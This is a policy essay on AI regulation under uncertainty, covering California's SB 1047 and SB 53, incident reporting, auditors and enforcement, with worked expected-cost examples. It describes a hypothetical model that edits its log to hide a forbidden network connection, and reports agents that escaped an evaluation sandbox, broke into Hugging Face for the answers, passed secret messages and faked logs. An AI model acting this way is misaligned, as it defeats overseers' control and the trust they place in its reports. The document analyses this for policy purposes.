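The opposing view gained prominence during the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to be able to turn off models under their direct control and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold developers liable for harm.

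Five days before the governor vetoed the bill, 17 academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), a statement on how to legislate under uncertainty. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. They warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. They asked for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

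Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless say that transparency requirements for advanced models would help people analyze risks, and that a registry of capable models might help too. They also want a system for reporting harm after release. So they accept a good part of premise 4, and reserve their high standard of evidence for laws that commit a country to more than disclosure.

Casper and colleagues still object that the statement gives regulators no particular role in most of this. They also find its milestones too vague to guide anyone. One milestone is a taxonomy of AI risks, which other researchers had already published. They also point out that the statement did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors.

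In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems", with no exception for record-keeping. He cites earlier false alarms as evidence. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet developers have since released far more powerful models with, in his view, minimal effects on security. Others predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 American presidential election, but he saw no meaningful example of this.

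Casado has an obvious interest in the matter, which he conceded at an event that Fortune (2024) covered. Still, GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm. But his account of security is out of date, because models have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. His condition is also hard to meet without the kind of rule it would postpone. To learn how much AI adds to attackers' abilities, researchers need test results, usage data and incident reports, and developers hold most of these.

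Governor Gavin Newsom gave more mixed reasons for the veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he insisted that any California approach be based on "empirical evidence and science". But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that developers must adopt safety protocols, which amounts to accepting premise 1. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever their use, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous.

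The bill's supporters found this hard to follow. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that the bill would mainly have required developers who spend $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. In a California State Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. The news site Transformer read many such calls for evidence as implying that policy should leave catastrophic risks alone until people know more about them.

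When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he was working with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the 17 academics, and other experts on a science-based analysis of where frontier models were heading, as reported in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Only a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the published safety plans but dropped the shutdown requirement. Like the vetoed bill, the new law selects models by the computing power used to train them, so his objection about small but dangerous models applies to it too.

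### What records are worth

A hypothetical example shows when requiring records is better than waiting or acting at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new kind of model poses a severe hazard. If it does and nobody intervenes, the loss is $1.5 billion. A strict rule would prevent that loss, but it would cost $100 million whether or not the hazard is real, because it would also keep useful products off the market.

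With no further information, the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.05 × 1,500 = 75. This is less than the loss of 100 from acting, so not acting has the lower expected loss. This is the simplest argument for waiting, and it is correct given these numbers.

Now suppose the law makes developers keep and report records, and that these always reveal a real hazard in time. Legislators then impose the strict rule only when they need it, which happens 5% of the time, and the expected cost falls to 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the records reveal a real hazard only 40% of the time, the expected cost is

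0.05 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 1,500) = 47

If nobody acts on the records, the cost stays at 75 however good they are.

| Policy | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Impose the strict rule at once | 100 |
| Do nothing | 75 |
| Require records, but nobody acts on them | 75 |
| Require records that reveal a real hazard 40% of the time, and act on them | 47 |
| Require records that always reveal a real hazard, and act on them | 5 |

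These figures leave out the cost of the records themselves. Let r be the chance that the records reveal a real hazard in time, and a the chance that somebody then imposes the strict rule. The saving is

0.05 × r × a × (1,500 − 100) = 70 × r × a

Records are worth requiring if they cost less than this amount. With r = 0.4 and a = 1, the limit is 28. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone acts on the records, the limit falls to 14. Doubling the quality of the records raises the limit as much as doubling the readiness to act on them. Most of Casper and colleagues' 15 objectives are meant to improve records, and the five-step argument needs a premise about whether anyone will act on them, but has none.

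Records can also raise false alarms. Suppose they do so in 10% of the cases where the model is harmless, and legislators impose the strict rule in response each time. This adds 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.5 to the expected cost and cuts the saving from 28 to 18.5. The saving disappears at a false alarm rate of about 29%. Casado's list of false alarms is therefore relevant even to a rule that only requires information.

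The example can also account for Newsom's worry about a false sense of security, in which published safety plans would make everyone less careful and a hazard more likely. If records work 40% of the time, the chance of a real hazard would have to rise from 5% to about 8% before the law did more harm than good. That is a large increase, but nobody has shown that it couldn't happen.

### How the alternatives fare

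New Zealand's leaky homes show the risk of rules that specify only outcomes. In the early 1990s the country replaced detailed building rules with a code that required results, such as keeping out water, and let builders choose how to achieve them. Many builders used new kinds of cladding that let water in and trapped it, often over untreated timber. Local inspectors approved the work. Tens of thousands of homes leaked, many rotted, and repairs cost billions of dollars.

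The required result was clear in that case, but an inspector looking at a finished wall couldn't tell whether it would still be dry in ten years. An outcome rule for AI would have the same problem, and often the required result would be unclear too. Coglianese and Crum add that companies may learn to score well on the required test without reducing the danger.

But the leaky homes do not show that plans and records would have worked better. A fixed rule requiring treated timber would have prevented much of the rot, and builders had long known that treated timber lasts. Premise 3 is too sweeping because legislators can require a safeguard that is already known to work without measuring the whole hazard. Secure storage for model weights may be one such safeguard.

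Liability applies only after harm has occurred. Coglianese and Crum count this as an advantage, since nobody has to predict whether the data, the design or the training will be at fault. But victims must show who caused the damage, and the developer, a company that adapted the model and the user may all blame one another. Courts also often ask whether the harm was foreseeable, which is hard to answer when a model behaves in ways that surprise even its developers.

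Liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent very large losses. In the example above, suppose the developer could pay at most 300 before going bankrupt. Its expected liability is 0.05 × 300 = 15, or 7.5 if victims have only a 50% chance of proving their case. It would therefore not spend 40 on a precaution that prevents an expected loss of 75. Liability works best for harms that are small enough for companies to pay for and common enough to trace, which excludes catastrophes. Required records could make liability work better by giving courts evidence to examine.

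*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government authorizes and supervises. In return, a developer would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of its models if a body confirmed that it met a heightened standard of care. Several bodies would compete with different methods, which is sensible when nobody knows which method is best. But each body would still have to decide what counts as adequate care, and if it set the standard too low, victims of misuse would also lose their claim against the developer.

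When nobody knows whether a model is safe, a purely procedural law allows the developer to release it, while a licensing law forbids release until the developer has satisfied a regulator. If the license depends on proof of safety, the regulator faces the same measurement problem. For a hazard such as misalignment, it would have to refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, or approve models on its own judgment.

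A license could depend instead on the regulator's approval of the developer's safety plan. This procedural requirement would let the regulator refuse a license without an agreed measure of risk. It would also close the largest gap in the American state laws, which let a developer report a danger and release the model anyway. But it needs officials who can tell a good plan from a bad one and who will delay a valuable product if the plan is bad.

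Hard limits are the clearest exception to premise 3. A state could ban training a model with more than a certain amount of computing, and enforce the ban without knowing anything about the hazard. The existing state laws use a computing threshold to define which models they cover. Legislators would need a measure of risk only to show that they had put the limit in the right place. The same is true of a temporary pause on training more powerful models.

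Coglianese and Crum reject a ban on general-purpose AI by comparing it to banning knives because some people misuse them, which would do humanity a great deal of harm. The comparison holds only if the harm from misusing AI stays within familiar bounds, but that harm could include blacking out a country, which no one can do with a knife.

A pause has other difficulties. It delays benefits as well as dangers, and if only one country pauses, developers elsewhere can carry on. It also has to end at some point, and somebody must then decide whether it is safe to continue. That decision will be no easier than it was at the start unless researchers have learned to measure the hazard by then.

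### Whether deep uncertainty calls for stricter rules

In the worked example, doing nothing was cheaper than the strict rule because the chance of a real hazard was 5%. The strict rule becomes cheaper once the chance exceeds 100/1,500, or about 6.7%. If premise 2 is right that nobody can measure the hazard well, then nobody can confidently say the chance is 5% rather than 7%, and the restrictive claim loses its support. A person can accept every premise about measurement and still conclude that the law should be strict.

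Disagreement among experts can strengthen this objection. Suppose half the experts put the chance at 1% and the other half at 20%, and legislators have no reason to trust one group more. The average is 10.5% and the expected loss is 157.5, so the strict rule is clearly cheaper. When most estimates are low, a few high ones can raise the average substantially, while even an estimate of zero can lower it only a little.

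Some people would ignore probabilities and compare only the worst cases. The worst case is a loss of 100 with the strict rule and 1,500 without it, so this method favors the strict rule. Comparing the avoidable loss from each mistake also favors it, because adopting the rule when it isn't needed wastes 100, while omitting it when it is needed wastes 1,400.

Casper and colleagues use the example of Challenger to argue that the available evidence tends to miss unprecedented disasters. If they are right, having little evidence is a weak reason to postpone substantive rules, though they concede that it can be a legitimate one.

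The usual objection to worst-case reasoning is that it ignores how unlikely a disaster is, so it would have kept GPT-2 off the market, along with almost any technology that somebody can imagine causing a catastrophe. Strict rules may also have terrible worst cases, such as delaying a medical treatment for years or pushing AI development to less careful companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance about risk. As Casper and colleagues report, they argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful without past data to calibrate them, and that policymakers should not act on speculation.

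Both sides start from the lack of evidence, so neither can settle the dispute by pointing to it. They have to judge how likely and how bad the hazard is, and how good the records would be. Suppose the hazard has a 10% chance of occurring and the strict rule has an expected loss of 100. Requiring records that work 40% of the time, and waiting for what they reveal, has an expected loss of 0.1 × 940 = 94, which is slightly better. If the records work only 30% of the time, the expected loss from waiting rises to 108, and the strict rule is better. If the chance of the hazard is 20%, the expected loss from waiting is 188 even with the better records.

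The modest claim still holds. People who favor a strict rule should also want records, because good records can show that the rule is unnecessary. If a model has a 10% chance of being harmful, perfect records would cut the rule's expected cost from 100 to 10 by letting legislators exempt harmless models from it.

Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that could help both sides by matching conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about the odds of a disaster could still agree in advance on what to do if a developer reports that its model can attack a power grid unaided. Such an agreement would make it more likely that somebody acts on the records. The American state laws contain no such blueprint. A report of a dangerous capability triggers no state limit, so legislators would have to start debating the response after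 the report arrived.

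## How required records build knowledge and skill

The worked example assumed that records reveal a real hazard 40% of the time. Defenders of procedural requirements expect that figure to rise with practice. A company that has to report incidents needs staff and a method for doing it. If several companies use similar methods, readers can compare the results. Regulators and outside researchers then learn which warning signs matter and which safeguards fail, and they can ask better questions the following year.

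An incident can teach officials something only if the company notices it, the law covers it, the report contains enough detail, and someone understands what it means. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have, all four succeed 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time, about the figure in the example. If officials understand only one report in ten, that falls to 0.8³ × 0.1 ≈ 5%. Even if legislators always act on what they learn, the records in the example are then worth about $3.6 million instead of $29 million.

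### The reasoning behind California's law

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the group's advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They took no position on any particular bill.

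The California Report argues that AI evaluation has no methods as rigorous as medicine's randomized trials, so policymakers should also use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, and adopt policies that generate better evidence. Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do and have no common norms for sharing that knowledge, so the report favors requiring them to publish information under clear standards that policymakers set, with outside evaluators and whistleblowers as a check. It also favors incident reporting, because even a perfectly designed safety policy will miss some harms. An incident report might prompt an existing agency to use powers it already has, or show that it needs new ones.

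Legislators copied parts of the California Report into SB 53's findings almost word for word. The report named three key ways to increase transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The statute's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, leave out third-party evaluations. Legislators had also removed a yearly audit from the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that they did not set clear standards for disclosure either. Two companies can therefore comply with documents that nobody can usefully compare.

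*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53, calls the underlying problem an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

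Singer, Bateman and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but they say California still needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also list basic questions the state has to settle early, such as how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report and Cuéllar worked on both, so this is a friendly assessment, and its list of gaps is more persuasive than its praise.

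### One incident, from discovery to yearly summary

Suppose a developer uses a model internally to look for flaws in power-grid software. On March 2, 2026, an engineer notices that the model has edited its own activity log to hide a connection to a forbidden network. The engineer has to recognize that this is more than a software bug and tell someone with the authority to act. That person, probably with a lawyer, must decide whether the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it does, the company has until March 17 to report it.

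The company files through a confidential online portal run by the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, part of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The center's page also invites reports from the public. The company must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to attach the log, explain how the engineer caught the edit or say what it did next.

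Cal OES must review the report and may pass it to other parts of government. From January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary that combines information from the incidents it has reviewed. The statute, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

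So ten months after the engineer's discovery, a reader might learn only that one company reported one case of deception during internal use. An engineer at another company would not know what to look for in their own logs. Cal OES could make the report much more useful by describing the method without naming the company, but so few companies train such models that the details might still identify it.

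### The breach that fell below the threshold

The law's first major test came in the summer of 2026, when agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from an isolated environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that the breach met the definition of a critical safety incident that all three state laws share. It caused no physical injury and limited financial harm, so it could qualify only as deception of the developer, and the public didn't know at the time whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The breach also fell far short of a catastrophe as the laws define it.

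A Cal OES official told legislators on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence of deception became public only after the state had answered, and only because OpenAI had let outsiders investigate. Arnold and Llerena object to this order of events because reports are meant to produce such information. They would require companies to report unexpected behavior, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures, even when nobody has been harmed.

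The investigators still taught the public much more than a required report would have. They found, for instance, that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited their investigation to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity weeks earlier, in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, which were the questions most relevant to whether the company was getting better at handling incidents.

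California did learn from the episode. The state report behind Newsom's November proposals also recommended broader incident reporting and verified plans for shutting down models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency that wrote the report consulted Cal OES and outside experts. But the public had learned of the best-known incidents behind the recommendations from the companies, outside investigators and the press. SB 53 helped mainly by showing officials that its definition was too narrow.

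### Skill inside companies

To learn from its incidents, a company needs to put a named person in charge of deciding what to report, run the same tests on each new model, and keep the results to compare with later ones. The state laws encourage all three but give little detail on how to do them. Illinois comes closest to defining the named person's role. Its auditors must assess whether the developer has designated senior staff to oversee compliance and given them real authority, according to the Assembly privacy committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California auditing bill.

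It is hard to tell how much of this skill the laws have created. Cal OES says the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. So for the leading companies, the law probably adds more consistency than new skill. The effect could be larger for a company new to the field, which may have to build the whole system.

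The wording of one duty could even discourage testing. Large developers must regularly send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so a company that assesses less has less to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip a risk assessment, or do it less rigorously, if it triggers a reporting duty but has no minimum content. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring developers to publish and follow an approach to internal-use risk, but developers can easily comply with a vague approach.

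Arnold and Llerena prefer regular reports that meet minimum requirements and cover models the public can't yet use. Companies often run their strongest models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in the hacking test. A fixed schedule also means staff don't have to rush an assessment to meet a release date.

### Whether anyone in government can read the filings

Required filings build knowledge and skill outside the company only if someone outside it reads them. Arnold and Llerena make this point about state agencies with limited authority, where society pays for the reports but gets little of the benefit.

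California's staffing plans give some support to the worry. The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget would give Cal OES two positions and $618,000 a year for SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The office would have 1,914 positions in total. The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help local governments plan pet rescues during evacuations. The Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year.

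Two people may well be enough to read everything that arrives. If ten large developers each sent a summary every three months, the office would receive 40 a year, less than one a week. Understanding the summaries is harder, since even METR's evaluators struggled to interpret Anthropic's internal data, and an official with a short summary has much less to work with. The budget proposal also describes the job as setting up ways to submit incident reports and risk summaries, and does not mention analyzing them.

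Officials also need to be able to ask follow-up questions. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed what they wanted to know, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Nobody could write such a list fully in advance, so Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have powers to investigate and to change what reports must contain.

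The state is competing with AI companies for people who could do this work. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at Cal OES. Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI. These are only three people, but they show that both a state office and AI companies can recruit from this field.

California could also get help from other governments in reading what companies file. Arnold and Llerena point out that the European AI Office will receive information relevant to American safety, and that the EU's AI Act allows it to be shared with other countries under confidentiality agreements. The British AI Security Institute has technical staff who could help interpret companies' reports. But some state laws restrict sharing companies' internal-use assessments, which may be the most useful filings for national security.

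A lack of skilled readers is especially dangerous when a record lists nothing. In 2025 about 200 California state agencies reported using no high-risk automated systems, despite ample evidence to the contrary, according to CalMatters' *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government* (2025). Those reports covered the government's own use of AI, but the first yearly summary under SB 53 could raise the same problem. A count of zero might mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition excluded what did happen, or that companies failed to report it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

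### Readers and assessors outside government

Some outside groups read published safety documents at no cost to the state. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said that its safety report for the model had clarified ambiguous language in its framework (Nolan, 2026, *Fortune*). In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

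Both complaints depended on outsiders being able to compare a company's promises with what it published. The February dispute also exposed a passage that OpenAI itself considered ambiguous, a modest example of learning from a required document. But watchdogs can't make such comparisons with confidential filings, and they can spot a missing assessment much more easily than a bad one.

Judging the assessments takes specialists with access to the company. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to develop this profession. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the law, which check the internal controls, processes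 or systems a company needs to comply with state law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) adds that AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. A 2025 version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, would have required the state to keep reports of an auditor's misconduct for ten years after the auditor left the register.

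There is strong evidence of a shortage of qualified people, though nobody seems to have counted them. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's SB 813 analysis. They said it had neither common standards nor enough resources for such complex work. These groups opposed AB 1405, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But the committee, whose chair wrote that bill, also saw the lack of rules on who may audit, and by what standards, as the main obstacle to requiring audits. One organization, METR, both reviewed Anthropic's risk report and helped investigate OpenAI's breach. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers, who would write the rules, are still learning what evaluators do.

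A register can exclude incompetent or conflicted auditors, but it can't give the others a reliable way to assess risk where none exists. The July version of SB 813 set separate standards for ordinary auditors, who would check compliance with state law, and verification organizations, which would judge whether a model went substantially beyond it. To qualify, a verification organization would have to be able to verify that a model's risk was appropriate and would stay that way, which nobody can yet do reliably for misalignment. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that legislators amended the bill three more times in August, but no rewording could provide the missing method.

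Anthropic gave the best answer to this objection in 2024, in a passage the committee quotes. It said that nobody yet knew which standards outside testers should apply, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype. This is plausible where testers can see whether they were right, as when they predict that a safeguard will hold and attackers then break it. It is less convincing for rare disasters, because an auditor could approve weak safeguards for years without discovering that they were weak.

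The auditing profession also needs customers, and the July version of SB 813 would not have guaranteed them because it was voluntary. Illinois will provide the first steady demand by requiring yearly audits from January 2028, a year before the deadline for California's register of auditors. California may add more demand, since the November recommendations would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. If legislators require audits faster than the profession can train people, companies may end up buying reports from undertrained auditors.

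Different rules in each state could make audit reports harder to compare, because auditors would apply different standards. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills because they would create a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing. Its objection has merit here, even though its members have an interest in lighter rules.

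An evaluator who depends on one developer for income also has a reason to be lenient with it. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, along with published standards and possibly licenses. It also proposed that evaluators publish their own review of a developer's risk report and be free to criticize the developer's conduct. The METR and Redwood investigators did not have that freedom at OpenAI, which decided what questions they could ask.

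## How documented procedures make enforcement possible

Suppose a state suspects that a developer has released a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The state could try to prove that the model is too dangerous, or that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run. It can win the case about the skipped test without knowing how dangerous the model is. Defenders of procedural requirements see this as a major advantage, because governments can enforce them before anyone can measure the risk well.

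### What the state would have to prove

| To show that the model is too dangerous | To show that the developer skipped a promised test |
| --- | --- |
| What level of risk the law treats as too high | That a law or the developer's own framework required the test |
| How likely it is that someone will attack a grid with the model's help | That the requirement covered this model at the time of release |
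| How much damage the attack would do | That the developer did not run the test, or ran a weaker one |
| How much the model adds to what attackers can already do | |
| How far the developer's safeguards reduce the danger | |

Every item on the left involves a measurement or value judgment that experts dispute, while the items on the right involve documents, dates and witnesses, which courts deal with every day. Expert testimony that the model is safe would not rebut the claim that the developer skipped the test. At most it might reduce the penalty, which in California depends on the severity of the violation.

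Some procedural duties depend on a judgment about risk, which makes them much harder to enforce than duties tied to dates and observable events. SB 53 requires a developer to report a deceptive model only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so a case about a late report could turn into an argument about how dangerous the model was. Company statements about risk raise the same problem. A court can check whether a company ran a test on March 2, but to show that a company's claim of low risk is false, the state has to measure the risk.

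### Four kinds of case

A missing or late filing is the simplest case. For a transparency report, the only question is whether it was on the company's website when the company released the model. Incident reports take more work because the 15 days run from the date of discovery. In the earlier example, the engineer noticed an edited log on March 2, so the report was due on March 17. If the company filed on April 10, the engineer's messages from the day of discovery would show that the report was 24 days late.

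A state can also sue a developer for departing from its own framework. If the developer commits in the framework to giving outside testers four weeks with each new model, and emails show that they got five days, the state can show the departure without establishing how long testers should have. But if the framework commits only to "adequate" time, the state has to argue that five days was inadequate.

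The state can also sue over false or misleading statements. AGORA's copy of SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making such statements about catastrophic risk, but bars only large ones from making them about compliance with a framework. Internal records show what the company knew when it made the statement, and so whether it can rely on the good-faith exception.

The last kind of case is a negligence suit by victims. Only the attorney general can collect penalties under SB 53, but the law adds to duties under other laws and leaves other remedies intact. Victims could therefore sue for negligence and use the company's framework as evidence of what it considered careful. They could also demand internal documents during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but that exemption alone would not stop a court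 from ordering the company to produce its own copy.

Victims would still have to prove that the model caused their losses, and a skipped test may be weak evidence of that. Records are more useful for deciding whether a developer was careless. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. If three of four developers tested for grid attacks and the fourth did not, a jury could see that the test was feasible without estimating how much risk it would have removed.

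### Penalties and powers

A large developer that breaks SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty covers missing or inadequate documents, unreported incidents, false statements and a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. The statute doesn't say how to count violations, so a company that skipped the same test on ten models might owe one penalty or ten. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't, because the penalty section applies only to large developers.

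A $1 million fine is about 18 hours of revenue for a company that barely counts as large. If skipping a test lets such a company release a model a week earlier, the fine may be worth paying. Bad publicity, or a court order under another law, would probably worry it more.

In New York, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers, a payments industry publication. Governor Hochul's office put the maximum for later violations at $3 million when she signed the bill. Illinois's SB 315 strengthens enforcement mainly by making violations easier to find, since an auditor's report could provide much of the evidence a prosecutor needs.

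The European Commission has far stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Under the AI Act, the Commission can also impose these fines on a provider that answers its information requests misleadingly or refuses it access to a model, so a company can't safely protect itself by withholding information.

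### Why the writing has to be compulsory

A company that writes down a danger creates evidence that it knew about it. Casper and colleagues argue that this pushes companies to be careful, an effect they call the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds", or the 7D effect. The effect is an incentive rather than a legal duty. A manager who has received a written warning about a model can't later claim ignorance, and so has a strong reason to deal with the problem.

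Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1981 California appeals court decision. A Ford Pinto had burst into flames when another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and there was evidence that the company could have fixed it at little cost per car. The jury awarded the passenger $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld the reduced award.

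The Ford case only partly supports the 7D effect. Ford's records helped the victims win, but keeping them had not led Ford to fix the car. The incentive works only if managers expect the records to come out and take that possibility seriously before anyone is hurt.

The same incentive also gives companies a reason to write nothing down. Casper and colleagues quote a 2016 guide from the legal website FindLaw on writing corporate documents that minimize litigation risk. In the guide's example, an engineer notices a possible design flaw and emails a supervisor, thinking this is helpful, but the email may later implicate the company in court.

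A hypothetical example shows how strong the temptation to avoid written warnings can be. Suppose a developer's engineers suspect a flaw that has a 10% chance of causing an accident with $200 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million and a fix costs $10 million, so the fix is worth making. If nobody writes anything down, victims have only a 25% chance of proving their case, and the developer's expected liability is 0.1 × 0.25 × $200 million = $5 million. If the developer ignores a written warning, assume the victims are sure to win.

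| What the developer does | Expected cost to the developer ($ million) |
| --- | --- |
| Writes nothing and fixes nothing | 5 |
| Records the flaw and fixes it | 10 |
| Records the flaw and ignores it | 20 |

Once a flaw is on record, fixing it costs the developer less than ignoring it, as the 7D effect predicts. But not recording the flaw costs even less. If records are voluntary, a developer that keeps them honestly pays twice as much as one that doesn't record flaws.

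A legal requirement to report the flaw changes this, but a small fine alone does little. Even if the state always caught the omission and fined the developer $1 million, silence would cost $6 million and still be the cheapest choice. But a court might also treat the missing report as a sign that the developer had something to hide. If that raised the victims' chance of winning from 25% to more than 45%, fixing the flaw would become the cheapest choice. In this example, compulsory records work mainly because courts may hold a missing record against the developer.

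Mandatory disclosure has two other advantages. A company can have its lawyers commission a risk assessment and then claim that the assessment is confidential legal advice, but it can't do this with a document that the law requires it to publish or file. And as Casper and colleagues point out, companies that disclose voluntarily can choose the facts that make them look good.

Companies that speak frankly about risk can have their words used against them in court. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also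 cites Anthropic's warning in a securities filing that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. Executives may respond to such suits by being less candid in interviews, but they have less freedom in securities filings because the law requires companies to tell investors about material risks.

SB 53 requires only some of the records useful for enforcement. Its five-year retention rule covers the unredacted versions of published documents, but not test results or activity logs. The company in the earlier example could probably delete the log that its model had edited, unless an investigation or lawsuit was already expected.

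### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. But its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, he opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, and at the end of September he served the company with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

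Bonta sued OpenAI less than seven weeks later, on November 16. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law rather than SB 53. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

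The suit combines the two kinds of case in the table at the start of this section. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people by saying that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight when it did not follow its own internal policies. He can prove this by comparing what OpenAI said with what it did. Proving the nuisance claim is closer to proving that the models are unsafe, because a court would have to find that OpenAI's testing unreasonably endangers the public. If the deception claim succeeds and the nuisance claim fails, the result will support the view that broken promises are easier to prove than danger. The opposite result would suggest that judges are more prepared to assess AI hazards than defenders of procedural rules assume.

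OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the breach. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

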